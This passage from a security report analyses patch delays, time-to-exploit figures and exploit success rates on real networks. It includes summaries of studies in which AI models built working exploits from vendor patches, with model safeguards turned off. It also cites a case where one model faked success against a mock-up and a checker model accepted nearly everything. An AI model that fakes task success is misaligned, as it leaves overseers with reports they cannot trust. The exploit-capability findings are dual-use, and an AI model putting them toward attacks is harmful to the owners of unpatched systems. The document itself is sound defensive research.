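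The licence is only part of the cost. Omdia analysts quoted in Computer Weekly call cost the defining constraint for small and medium-sized businesses. Dochy says these businesses often need new hardware to migrate, cannot buy in bulk and may have no IT staff. The hardware claim is hard to reconcile with Lansweeper's own figure of 2.8%. For most small companies, the larger cost is probably the time needed to upgrade each PC and check that its programs still work.

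Small companies also face less pressure from outside. Dochy notes that they are less likely to have insurance that requires supported software. They also cannot legitimately rely on the cheap consumer version of ESU, because Microsoft forbids its commercial use and does not offer it to PCs in kiosk mode, which locks a machine to a single task.

### Same average delay, different schedules

Two organisations can report the same average patching delay even though one installs patches every day and the other waits for a maintenance window every two months. Omelchenko (2026), in *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model*, examines this with hypothetical organisations that all have an average delay of 30 days. For an organisation that patches in batches, the average wait is:

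m = T/2 + T(1 − α)/α

T is the number of days between batches, and α is the share of outstanding fixes that each batch installs. The first term is the average wait for the next batch, and the second is the extra wait for fixes that a batch misses. Monthly batches that install two-thirds of outstanding fixes give an average wait of 15 + 15 = 30 days, the same as batches every two months that install everything (30 + 0 = 30 days).

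A worked example shows how different these schedules are in practice. Suppose a fix becomes ready just after a batch has gone out, and a third organisation patches continuously, fixing one-thirtieth of its remaining machines each day. The shares of machines still vulnerable would be:

| Days after the fix is ready | Continuous | Monthly batches | Two-monthly batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51% | 100% | 100% |
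| 40 | 26% | 33% | 100% |
| 60 | 13% | 11% | 0% |

If the fix had been ready just before a batch, the organisation that patches every two months would have installed it everywhere almost at once. An attacker with a new exploit would therefore find either all of its machines vulnerable or none, depending on the date. At the organisation that patches continuously, the attacker would find some vulnerable machines for months.

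Omelchenko defines "capacity" as how much pressure from adapting attackers a defence can withstand before they change their methods faster than it installs fixes. Compared with continuous patching, patching in monthly batches reduces capacity by 5.2%, and patching every two months reduces it by 17.4%. When Omelchenko varied the attackers' speed of adaptation 16-fold, the loss stayed between 3% and 8% for monthly batches and above about 12% for two-month batches. Dividing the machines into groups that update on different days of the month only reduced the loss from monthly patching to 5.0%.

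These percentages do not estimate any real company's risk of a break-in. Omelchenko invented the scores for attackers' pressure, choosing them to show a case where the schedule changes the verdict. The point about averages follows from the timing alone, not from those scores.

### Why unpatched machines cluster

Most of these causes affect whole groups of machines, so the unpatched ones are unlikely to be scattered at random. They tend to share one of three things:

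- **Role:** If a manufacturer has not approved an update, every scanner of that model goes without it. Libeer notes that old systems cluster in kiosks, shops and other special-purpose uses.
- **Site:** On the Australian agency's country servers, patches took so long to install that the work overran its permitted hours. Fixing this took seven months instead of the planned two weeks. In TXOne's survey, one in six organisations said that more than 75% of their operational infrastructure depended on legacy Windows.
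- **Owner:** When a contractor or department falls behind, all the machines it looks after fall behind together.

What an intruder finds depends on how the unpatched machines are clustered. Suppose a company's network has 50 separate parts with 20 machines each, and 90 of the 1,000 machines are unpatched. If the 90 were scattered at random, about 43 parts would contain at least one. If they were packed as tightly as possible, only five parts would contain any, and in four of those every machine would be unpatched.

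Real networks must lie between these extremes. The evidence for clustering is indirect, since it comes from the causes of delay and from differences between sectors, not from maps of individual networks. But it is strong enough to conclude that a company-wide average is a poor guide to any one part of the network. An intruder may find nothing to exploit among the well-kept office PCs where they start, but find old flaws on almost every machine if they reach the factory floor or the radiology department.

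## How soon do working exploits appear, and is AI shortening the time?

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit was −7 days in 2025, meaning that on average attackers were using a flaw a week before its vendor released a fix. Kutscher's employer, Google's incident-response business Mandiant, spent more than 500,000 hours investigating intrusions that year. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

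This average combines zero-days, which are first exploited before a patch exists, with n-days, which a prompt patch does stop. Slow patching therefore still matters, even though exploitation begins a week before the patch on average.

### What a mean of −7 days hides

One very early exploit can make the mean time to exploit negative even if attackers use most flaws only after disclosure. Suppose they use one flaw 182 days before its disclosure, as they did with the Windows kernel flaw CVE-2024-21338, and nine others 12 days after. The mean is (−182 + 9 × 12) ÷ 10, or −7.4 days, but an organisation that patched everything within 11 days of disclosure would have been in time for nine of the ten. Attackers may routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists, as Kutscher concludes from the mean of −7 days, but that mean isn't enough to establish it.

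Google's figures suggest that the mean time to exploit is a poor guide to the proportion of exploited flaws that are zero-days. Its analysts tracked 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023, of which 97 were zero-days, and reported a mean time to exploit of five days. If that mean covered all 138 flaws, it was positive even though 70% of them were zero-days.

The number of exploited zero-days has not grown since then either. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The mean fell by about 12 days over the same period, so something else must have contributed. Attackers may have had longer head starts or begun using n-days sooner, or investigators may have become better at finding early traces of an attack. Of these, only earlier use of n-days would give organisations a new reason to patch faster.

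The mean also excludes flaws with no known attacks, which are the great majority. Qualys counted 48,172 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025. Of these, 357 (0.74%) allowed remote attacks, had working exploit code and were being used by attackers.

### What the dated records contain

In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) of CIRCL in Luxembourg tried to calculate these intervals for each flaw from public records. They gathered 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation from several catalogs, honeypots and online posts. They object to a single mean because zero-days and n-days have intervals of opposite sign, so they report the two groups separately.

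| Order of events in the records | Flaws | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Patch first, then exploitation | 307 | 188 days |
| Exploitation first, then patch | 59 | 7.6 days |
| Disclosure first, then exploitation | 2,389 | 298 days |
| Exploitation first, then disclosure | 69 | 4.3 days |
| Disclosure first, then a public exploit | 1,337 | 610 days |

The median of 298 days from disclosure to exploitation differs from Mandiant's figure of −7 days mainly because most exploitation dates in public records are the dates on which a catalog listed the flaw. If CISA lists a flaw from 2015 in 2026, the records show an interval of 11 years, even if attacks began in the first week after disclosure. Only 875 of the flaws have a date on which a honeypot or similar sensor first detected an attack.

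Even fewer flaws have a patch date, only 590 of the 3,758 (15.7%). Bonhomme and Dulaunoy excluded 135 of these because their exploitation date fell on a day when a catalog added a large batch, and another 89 because they were patched and exploited on the same day in an unknown order. Of the remaining 366, 59 had a patch date later than the exploitation date. For 50 of those 59, the exploitation date is the day a catalog listed the flaw, and for 42 the patch is Red Hat's, which may have come out after the original developer's fix. The 7.6-day figure therefore mostly measures the time from a listing to one distributor's update, and the true period without a fix could be longer or shorter.

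In a first run, on 28 October, a labelling error meant that 40% of the exploitation dates were actually the dates on which someone had published exploit code. Correcting this cut the number of flaws counted as exploited before disclosure from 458 to 86, and the median wait for a patch after exploitation from 39.5 to 10.6 days. Readers can't check Mandiant's mean for similar errors without the dates for each flaw.

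The 610-day figure for public exploits also needs care because the records miss code published earlier elsewhere. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite a 2020 study by Householder and colleagues that covered 75,807 CVEs and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them, about 4%. That code usually appeared quickly, with a median time to publication of 2 days, but a minority of very late exploits raised the mean to 91 days.

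### Which attacks faster patching could have stopped

Qualys compared how fast attackers and defenders acted on the 52 KEV flaws whose first exploitation it could date. Attackers exploited 26 of them before disclosure and three on the day of disclosure. For 88% of the 52, the average organisation took longer to fix the flaw than attackers took to exploit it.

Much of that 88% doesn't reflect how fast organisations patch, because it includes 29 flaws that attackers had already used by the time of disclosure, before anyone could fix them. Defenders lost on 46 of the 52 flaws overall, so excluding those 29 leaves 17 defeats out of 23, or 74%. Even this comparison is harsh, because it sets the first attack anywhere in the world against the mean time to close a flaw, which a few neglected machines can inflate. But some defeats also hold with the median. Attackers first used one flaw in F5's network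 appliances four days after disclosure, and the median time to close it was 231 days.

These 52 flaws may be better known than most, and zero-days attract a lot of research, so the share exploited before disclosure is probably well below half among KEV flaws in general. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's records, the share is about 3% (69 of 2,458), but that must be too low because catalog dates tend to be late.

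The share of the danger that comes from slow patching varies widely from flaw to flaw. The table splits the time from the first known attack to the average fix into days before disclosure and days after it.

| Flaw | First known attack | Mean days to fix after disclosure | Days of attacks before disclosure | Days of attacks between disclosure and the average fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinRAR, a file-compression program | 110 days before disclosure | 137 | 110 | 137 |
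| Cisco IOS XE | 30 days before | 263 | 30 | 263 |
| Spring4Shell | 2 days before | 266 | 2 | 266 |
| UnRAR, a tool for unpacking files | 70 days after | 178 | 0 | 108 |
| WebLogic | 71 days after | 242 | 0 | 171 |

The WebLogic flaw is the clearest case of avoidable risk. A patch had been available for more than two months when criminals began using the flaw, in some cases to install cryptocurrency-mining programs. An organisation that patched within ten weeks would have done so before any known attack. By contrast, attackers used the Windows kernel flaw for 182 days before its disclosure, and no patching schedule could have protected anyone during that time.

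Most zero-days fall between these cases, because attacks continue after the patch comes out. For the Cisco flaw, 90% of the days between the first attack and the average fix came after disclosure. A 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 zero-days on 11 million machines, cited by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, found that attack volume grew by up to 100,000 times after disclosure.

The three flaws that Mandiant encountered most often in its 2025 investigations partly follow this pattern. All three were zero-days in internet-facing business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. At least two groups used the flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before a patch existed, and three more used it afterwards. A company that patched SharePoint as soon as the fix came out would still have been exposed to the first two groups but might have escaped the other three.

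### How AI turns patches into exploits

Writing an exploit from a patch used to take specialists weeks. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (June 2026) cites a Mandiant analysis from 2020 in which 16 of 25 n-days took a month or more to exploit. In the paper, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic test how quickly the company's own Claude models can do the same work.

One test used 21 flaws that Microsoft fixed in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, in January and February 2026. Each AI model received what an attacker could obtain on the day of the patch, mainly the old and new program files, a comparison of the two, and Microsoft's public notice. It then worked without network access on a virtual machine that still had the flaw. The researchers first checked whether the model could crash Windows by triggering the flaw, which shows that it has found the right mistake.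 They then checked whether it could use the flaw to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary user account.

Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, caused a crash with 18 of the 21 flaws. The first crash took 31 minutes and all 18 took less than six hours, at a total cost of about $2,200. The model gained full control with eight flaws, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's public models, caused 15 crashes but never gained full control.

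The other test used 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 14 of them and working exploits for eight, the first in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 produced two exploits. The fixes appeared in Firefox's source code a median of 19 days before they were released to users, so an attacker who watched the code could have had an exploit before most users could install the fix.

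The tests were easier than a real attack in some ways. All the Windows flaws require an attacker who can already run programs on the machine, so the exploits would help only an intruder who was already inside. The Firefox test ran only the browser's JavaScript component. The researchers also set up the Windows machine to crash immediately on a memory error, prepared the file comparisons in advance, and turned off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models. They acknowledge that finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection take further work.

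Their conclusion that one person can now turn a month's patches into exploits "in a single afternoon" overstates their results. Mythos Preview gained full control with 8 of 21 Windows flaws, and its Firefox exploits took half a day. Even at that pace, exploit development is much faster than patching. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's machines and forces a restart only on day 11.

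The tests also suggest that Microsoft underestimates AI when it predicts which flaws attackers will exploit. It had rated exploitation of 14 of the 21 flaws as "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one of the "unlikely" ones. Administrators who use these ratings to decide which patches can wait may be delaying fixes for flaws that a model can exploit within a day.

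Anthropic's models had quickly improved at developing exploits. In its April 2026 assessment, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6, a model it had described a month before, succeeded almost 0% of the time at developing exploits by itself. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days* reports that Mythos Preview, given 100 Linux kernel flaws in the same assessment, picked 40 that looked exploitable and built working exploits for more than half of those.

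### Success rates in other studies

Success rates in academic studies range from 13% to 87%, mainly because the tasks differ. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on automated exploitation, cites several of these results. Agents using GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when given their descriptions, and a system called PoCGen exploited 77% of a set of flaws in small JavaScript packages. The best result on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 critical flaws in web applications, was 13%.

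The type of software seems to matter a great deal. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) compared 20 agents and then tried the best three on 80 real flaws. These three did well on simple code libraries but consistently failed on services that combined several components and required a login, which are common in company networks. The results are more than a year old, and Anthropic's tests show how much a new model can change results within a few months. But those tests did not include this kind of service, so they don't show whether agents still fail on it.

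Other studies show that reproducing a known flaw is cheap. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents triggered 47 Linux kernel flaws at a medium setting and 56 at the highest. Each success cost about $2.50 on average and took less than 20 minutes. Including failures, the average was $4 to $5 per flaw. *NICE* (2026) describes an agent that starts with only a CVE identifier, looks up public information about the flaw, including any exploit code, and tries to rebuild the attack on a test system. The agent used an inexpensive DeepSeek model and cost an average of $0.73 per CVE. These costs are far below Anthropic's $2,000 per Windows exploit because triggering a flaw, or adapting someone else's exploit, is much easier than gaining full control of a system from a patch alone.

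Published success rates can understate or overstate the danger. According to *FORGE*, a system called CVE-GENIE failed to set up the vulnerable software for 110 of 841 flaws, but an attacker's target is already running that software. Refusals also lower the rate, as *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) points out, but an attacker could use a model without such safeguards. The rate can also be too high, because a model may fake success. When CVE-GENIE's developers compared models for *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025), one often wrote exploits against a mock-up of the software, and another, used as the checker, accepted nearly everything. Anthropic's results are more convincing on this point, because its researchers reran each Windows exploit on a fresh machine and checked whether the user had gained full control.

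Faster exploits matter most for machines that get patched late. In Qualys' latest data, 68% of instances were still open a week after a KEV listing and 35% after four weeks. If patches spread at a similar pace after release, an exploit that arrived after one week would work on about twice as many machines as one that arrived after four. A Windows 10 PC that no longer receives fixes would be vulnerable in either case. For such a PC, the lower cost of exploits matters more than their speed, because attackers may find it worth paying for exploits of flaws they would once have ignored.

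### Whether AI has already changed real attacks

In Verizon's 2026 study, 31% of breaches began with the exploitation of a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Exploitation overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in for the first time in 19 years. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon attributes this more to organisations falling behind on patches than to attackers' use of AI, although it expects new models to make the problem worse. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research.

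Other accounts of the same study give AI a larger role. Infosecurity Magazine writes that Verizon suggested attackers might already be using AI to find and exploit more flaws. A press release carried by Barchart says AI has cut the time defenders have "from months to mere hours".

The press release's explanation of the 2025 figures doesn't fit the dates well. Google's estimate of the mean time to exploit fell from 63 days to five between 2018 and 2023, before the AI results described here. Qualys also counted more newly disclosed flaws with working exploits in use by attackers every year, from 131 in 2022 to 357 in 2025. If Anthropic's strongest public model still almost never built an exploit by itself in early 2026, AI agents working alone are very unlikely to have caused the 2025 rise. Attackers could still have used AI to speed up parts of their work. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report*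 (2026) found that they used it for reconnaissance, deceptive messages and writing malware, but attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to human and systemic failures.

This doesn't prove that slow patching caused the rise. The main evidence that patching got worse is that the share of KEV flaws that were fully remediated fell from 38% to 26%, and wider scanning may explain part of that drop. Faster patching also could not have prevented the first attacks on the zero-days that Mandiant encountered most often. Verizon is probably right that AI was not the main cause, but its data can't separate the effect of slow patching from that of a shift towards flaws that had no patch yet.

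None of these figures covers attacks after 2025, so they can't show what happened once models such as Mythos Preview existed. Individual cases from 2026 are a poor substitute. For example, researchers took 45 days to publish attack code for the Citrix flaw fixed in June 2026, but somebody may have had a private exploit much sooner.

### Official warnings and the growth in patches

On 1 May 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI reveals flaws that have accumulated in software for years. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, wrote that AI makes skilled people more likely to find and exploit flaws on a large scale, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. He expects the wave to affect both open-source and commercial software, Computer Weekly reports.

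The Australian Signals Directorate warned that defenders can no longer safely assume attackers are many months behind the best AI models, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. It noted that researchers had reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries with cheap models that anyone can download. If attackers can do the same, restricting access to the strongest models would give defenders little extra time.

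Two officials at the US agency CISA wrote in June that AI was "vastly increasing the pace" at which people discover vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. NCSC New Zealand (2026) put more weight on containing intruders, advising organisations to check that they could detect and limit malicious activity.

The number of patches has grown, as these agencies predicted. From January to November 2026, about 95,000 vulnerabilities received CVE identifiers, roughly twice the 48,172 that Qualys counted for all of 2025, though the two counts may not use exactly the same rules.

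The number of flaws known to be under attack has grown much less than the number of new CVEs. By early December, CISA had added only about a third more flaws to its catalog in 2026 than in all of 2025. The gap may narrow as investigators discover past attacks. But an organisation that treated every new CVE as equally urgent would have had twice as much work in 2026 as in 2025, most of it on flaws that no attacker is known to have used.

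## How often does a known exploit still work on a real network?

A public exploit often fails even when a scanner has reported the matching flaw on the target. *A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation* (Holm and Rodhe, 2020) reports 5,839 such attempts at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, of which 185 (3.2%) succeeded. Yet professional testers, who attack company networks with the owners' permission, nearly always find some flaw they can exploit. The security company Rapid7 (2018) exploited at least one flaw in 96% of the tests where its staff had internal network access.

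These results are compatible because an attacker can make many attempts on a network. If each attempt had a 3.2% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 96% of the time. But real outcomes are not independent, which strongly affects how much danger a few unpatched machines add.

### Five conditions for success

A scanner that reports a CVE has often done no more than match a software version to a list. For an exploit to succeed on that machine, five conditions must hold:

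- F: the flaw is really there, and the scanner has not misread the version.
- R: the vulnerable program is running and the attacker can reach it.
- C: the configuration allows the attack. A program may include a vulnerable component that it never uses, for example.
- N: no security control, such as a firewall or antivirus software, blocks the attack.
- W: the exploit code works on this particular version and setup.

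The chance of success on a machine with a reported flaw is then:

P(success) = P(F) × P(R | F) × P(C | F, R) × P(N | F, R, C) × P(W | F, R, C, N)

The vertical bar means "given that". With invented values of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 70%, the product is about 21%. An exploit can therefore fail on most machines even if each condition usually holds.

Each term after the first applies only to machines that meet the earlier conditions, so multiplying averages from separate studies can give the wrong answer. For example, a neglected server is more likely than others to have an old flaw, and probably also more likely to have outdated antivirus software. Multiplying the average rates for all servers would then underestimate how often an exploit works.

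No study cited here measures all five terms on the same machines. Simulated attacks give a rough idea of N, and one study of published exploits does the same for W. There is no general figure for F, R or C, because experiments and penetration tests mostly measure several conditions at once.

R is also hard to track. Synack's *BOD 26-04 Makes Exploitability the Priority Signal* points out that a machine can become reachable without anyone noticing, such as when someone adds a firewall exception or a cloud server gets a public address. Synack sells penetration tests, so it has a commercial interest in making this point.

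### Exploits on a cyber range

Holm and Rodhe scanned 1,179 machines on a cyber range, using login accounts so that the scanner could inspect each one from the inside. They then looked up the reported flaws in Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made exploits. Before each attempt, their software restored the machine to the state they had scanned and checked that it answered over the network. If an attack needed a user to open a malicious page or file, the software opened it. They discarded attempts that failed because the range malfunctioned.

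The experiment therefore removed many of the obstacles a real attacker faces. The remaining failures probably came mainly from scanner errors, unsuitable configurations and exploit code that did not fit the target, but the results don't show how much each contributed.

| Flaw | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS08-067, the Windows flaw that the Conficker worm used | 53 | 40 | 75% |
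| A flaw in the Firefox browser | 19 | 14 | 74% |
| MS17-010, the Windows flaw that EternalBlue uses | 236 | 33 | 14% |
| MS06-040, an older Windows flaw | 232 | 5 | 2% |
| All 194 exploits tested | 5,839 | 185 | 3.2% |

Of the 194 exploits, 157 never worked and two worked about three times in four, so the average success rate describes hardly any of them well.

The way the researchers counted attempts explains only a little of the low average. Some exploits require the target's exact version, and when an exploit could not detect it automatically, the researchers tried every version in turn, so most of those attempts were bound to fail. But even counting each exploit only once per machine, at most 185 of 4,945 cases succeeded, or 3.7%.

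The default settings probably matter more. The researchers changed only the settings that an exploit needed to run, as popular automated attack tools do. One exploit had 52 settings, and a skilled attacker could adjust more of them or rewrite the code. For example, Windows Embedded, an edition for single-purpose devices, has the MS08-067 flaw, but the Metasploit exploit for that flaw does not support the edition.

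An earlier experiment found an even lower success rate. In *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*, Holm and Sommestad (2017) made 1,223 attempts on 204 vulnerable machines, attacking only server software. Eight attempts succeeded, all through MS08-067. Holm and Sommestad concluded that such attacks were still too complicated for novices who could not tune them.

An attack's success can depend heavily on the tool used, so a network that withstands one tool may fall to another. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson ran automated attack tools on a cyber range for 1,700 hours. Lore compromised 97% of the machines on average, while Caldera compromised 7% and Infection Monkey none. Caldera did poorly in large part because it found only 27% of the machines. These figures describe whole attacks rather than single exploits.

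### How many public exploits run as published

Many published exploits need repair before they work. In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled 150 CVEs with published demonstrations of the flaw. Security researchers reproduced 42 of the flaws (28%) using only the published instructions, and 118 (79%) after repairs.

The repairs were often simple. For 27 flaws, the researchers combined instructions from several sources. For the other 49, they used a language model to fill in missing details, explain error messages or rewrite old code. One model traced the failure of an exploit for Dirty Cow, a well-known Linux flaw, to an incompatible compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The researchers used versions of GPT-4o. Newer models are far more capable, so an attacker could probably repair a larger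 share today.

Demonstrations that consisted of code worked immediately in 34 of 83 cases (41%, although the paper gives 51%). Those that described steps to carry out by hand worked immediately in only 8 of 67 (12%), often because the writer assumed that readers already knew the software.

An attacker's final success rate would probably be higher than 79%. The researchers never reproduced 32 of the flaws, 22 of them because they could not build a vulnerable system to test, which an attacker does not need to do. Without those 22, the rate is 118 out of 128, or 92%, though some of the 22 might also have failed for other reasons.

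But the researchers chose a system on which the demonstration should work, and a demonstration may only crash the program. So their figures are best read as a rough upper limit on W, the chance that public code works when nothing else blocks it.

Most flaws have no public exploit code that an attacker could repair. Dang and colleagues found demonstrations for 21% of the 234,982 CVEs published by July 2024. That is about five times the 4% that Householder and colleagues reported in 2020, probably in part because the newer study also searched bug trackers. Ready-made exploits are much scarcer. Metasploit supplied only 2,101 of the 470,921 reports that Dang and colleagues collected.

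### Penetration tests on live networks

Penetration tests show which exploits work on real company networks, but their published results seldom include the failures. Horizon3.ai's *The State of Cybersecurity in 2025* (2025) covers more than 50,000 tests that customers ran on their live networks in 2024 using the company's automated tool, NodeZero. The tool exploited 229 CVEs 99,924 times, or about twice per test. Of the 229, 170 were in the KEV catalog. NodeZero exploited the other 59 too, so a flaw's absence from the catalog doesn't mean its exploit will fail.

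We can't calculate a success rate from these numbers because Horizon3.ai does not report how many attempts failed. It also does not report how many tests included at least one success, so a few badly neglected networks could account for much of the total. Customers often repeat a test after fixing problems, so the same machine may appear several times. The company also builds its tests around flaws that its researchers expect to be easy to exploit. NodeZero's exploits therefore probably work more often than a random selection from Metasploit would.

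The tool compromised most hosts (individual machines) by means other than known flaws. It compromised 415,315 hosts in total, and its 99,924 exploits would account for only 24% of them even if each had compromised a different host. The exploits may have mattered more than this suggests, because one exploited server can yield passwords that open many other machines.

Rapid7's results have a clearer unit, because each test counts once. According to MSSP Alert, its testers exploited at least one vulnerability in 84% of 268 tests, including external ones. On internal networks, they exploited a configuration mistake in 96% of tests and captured at least one password or other credential in 86%.

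The 96% rate for vulnerabilities is eight years old, and the published summaries don't show how many of those vulnerabilities were known flaws with a public exploit. Human testers also choose promising targets and adjust their code, unlike the software in the Swedish experiments. The rate is good evidence that most internal networks had some exploitable weakness, but it doesn't tell us much about whether any particular exploit would work.

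### EternalBlue and BlueKeep

Two old Windows flaws show how long an exploit can remain useful. EternalBlue attacks a file-sharing flaw that Microsoft fixed in March 2017 (MS17-010). BlueKeep (CVE-2019-0708), which Microsoft fixed in May 2019, is a flaw in Remote Desktop, the feature for controlling a Windows machine remotely. Both can give an attacker complete control of a machine without a password.

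Vonahi Security, which sells an automated testing tool called vPenTest, still finds both. *Network Pentest Findings* (2025), an article Vonahi contributed to The Hacker News, covers more than 10,000 automated tests of internal networks. The table compares it with Vonahi's *Top 10 Critical Pentest Findings 2024* (2024).

| Finding | 2024 report | 2025 article |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated Windows systems | 14.3% | 24.9% |
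| BlueKeep | 6.0% | 4.4% |
| EternalBlue | 4.0% | 4.5% |

Vonahi calls these percentages the "% of occurrence", which presumably means the share of tests that produced the finding. If so, at least one of the two flaws appeared in between 4.5% and 8.9% of the tests in the 2025 article, depending on how often both occurred on the same network. The share of machines with either flaw must be much lower, since one vulnerable machine is enough for a finding.

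It is unclear how often vPenTest took over a machine through these flaws, because the article describes the findings as exploitable but does not state that the tool ran the exploit each time. A tester has good reason to hold back on a live network, since a failed attempt can crash the target, as Holm and Rodhe note. EternalBlue would have succeeded on 4.5% of all networks if Vonahi confirmed every finding by running the exploit, but on only about 0.6% if each affected network had one reported machine and the exploit worked on 14% of those machines, as it did on the Swedish range.

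The changes between the two editions are weak evidence of a trend. Vonahi Security's *Top 10 Critical Pentest Findings Report for 2025* lists the same ten findings in the same order as the 2024 report, but the list in The Hacker News article differs, so it is hard to know which tests each set of figures covers. The article appeared seven months before Windows 10 support ended, so the end of support can't explain the rise in outdated Windows systems. Vonahi may have gained customers with older machines or changed what it counts as outdated.

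A machine that still has BlueKeep or the flaw behind EternalBlue is probably running something like Windows 7 or Windows Server 2008 and has missed years of updates. The two flaws have little to do with the Windows 10 PCs that lost support in October 2025, because BlueKeep never affected Windows 10 and Microsoft released version 22H2 five years after it fixed the EternalBlue flaw. Machines with either flaw are a small minority, but an intruder who finds one can use an exploit that has been public for years.

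Attackers had easier options on most networks in Vonahi's tests. On 78% of the networks, an attacker could impersonate another machine by answering a type of name lookup called multicast DNS, and might capture passwords that way. According to The Hacker News, configuration mistakes accounted for half of the risks the tests found, missing patches for 30% and weak passwords for 20%.

### How often security controls stop an attack

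Some companies estimate N, the chance that no control blocks an attack, by running simulated attacks on live networks. Picus Security, which sells software for this, analysed more than 338 million simulated attacks on its customers' systems between January and June 2026. Underhill (2026), in *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*, reports that controls prevented 69% of them, up from 62% in 2025. Controls prevented only 37% of the actions that an attacker takes after logging in to a network. Mitchell (2026), in *Picus report finds gaps in post-compromise defence*, confirms that the simulations ran in production environments.

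So nearly a third of all simulated attacks got through, and nearly two-thirds of those that started from inside. These shares can't be used directly as N in the formula, because the simulations cover many techniques besides exploits. According to Underhill, controls blocked about 90% of attempts to move to another machine by starting a Windows service there, but only about 10% of attempts to look around and collect data. Neither article gives a separate figure for exploits of unpatched flaws. The average also counts each simulated action separately, so customers who run the most simulations influence it the most.

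Qualys claims more broadly that only "a fraction" of the flaws it scores as highly exploitable pose a real risk once you account for a company's controls, but it doesn't give a number. Its 0.74% figure is the share of all CVEs disclosed in 2025 that came under attack, so it doesn't show how many reported flaws an attacker could exploit on a given company's machines.

The claim supports a Qualys product, TruConfirm, that checks flaws by trying to exploit them. According to Qualys' *TruConfirm Overview*, the tool sends a harmless payload that reads no data and changes nothing. If the payload produces a small signal, the attacker's route to the vulnerable code is open. This tests R, C and part of N more directly than a version match can. However, antivirus software might ignore a harmless signal but stop a real attacker's malicious program, so a confirmed flaw does not guarantee that an attack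 would succeed.

One customer's result suggests the fraction might be small. SecurityBrief reports that a global industrial company had rated 63% of its vulnerabilities as critical by their CVSS score, a standard measure of severity. After using a Picus product to test them against its defences, the company cut its list of critical patches by 85%. If that list covered the same 63%, about 9% of the company's vulnerabilities would still have counted as critical. Picus had an incentive to publicise a favourable case, and other companies may have weaker controls.

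Results like this also go out of date. Underhill notes that a changed setting or a broken connection between security tools can reopen a route that a test found closed. An installed patch, however, protects the machine even if the controls around it change or fail.

### From one machine to a whole fleet

Suppose a flaw affected 500 of a company's machines, and 9% of them are still vulnerable a year later, as in Qualys' latest data. That leaves 45 machines. If an attacker can try an exploit on all of them, with a 10% chance of success on each, the exploit would work on an average of 4.5 machines. The chance that it works on at least one depends on how strongly the outcomes on different machines are correlated.

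If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 45 attempts fail is 0.9⁴⁵, or about 0.9%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%. At the other extreme, one shared control determines every outcome. For example, all 45 machines might run the same antivirus product, which has a 90% chance of recognising the exploit. The attempts then all succeed or all fail, so the chance of at least one success is only 10%.

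Between these extremes, the machines may form independent groups, with the machines in each group sharing the control that determines the outcome. With g groups, the probability is 1 − 0.9ᵍ.

| How the 45 machines are grouped | Chance that at least one falls |
|---|---|
| One group of 45 | 10% |
| 5 groups of 9 | 41% |
| 15 groups of 3 | 79% |
| 45 separate machines | 99% |

Real networks lie between the extremes because some of the five conditions apply to many machines at once and others vary from machine to machine. The attacker uses the same code everywhere, and a company often has one antivirus product and one set of firewall rules, so N and W tend to be shared. F and R vary more, since one machine may be switched off and another may be on a part of the network that the attacker can't reach. C is shared among office PCs that an IT department sets up from one standard template, but it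 often varies among servers for different programs.

A shared condition also limits how much extra machines raise the chance that an exploit works on at least one of them. Suppose the antivirus software has a 50% chance of missing the exploit, and if it does, each machine has an independent 20% chance of being compromised. Each machine still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the 45 is compromised is almost exactly 50%, and it would be almost the same with 450 machines.

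The Swedish results suggest that shared causes strongly affect whether an exploit works on different machines. If outcomes were independent and each attempt had the average success rate of 3.2%, an attacker who tried one exploit on 45 machines would have a 77% chance of taking at least one. But only 37 of the 194 exploits worked on any machine, so an exploit picked at random had a 19% chance of working anywhere on the range. This comparison is rough, because the researchers tried each exploit only about 30 times on average, and some that always failed might have worked on other machines.

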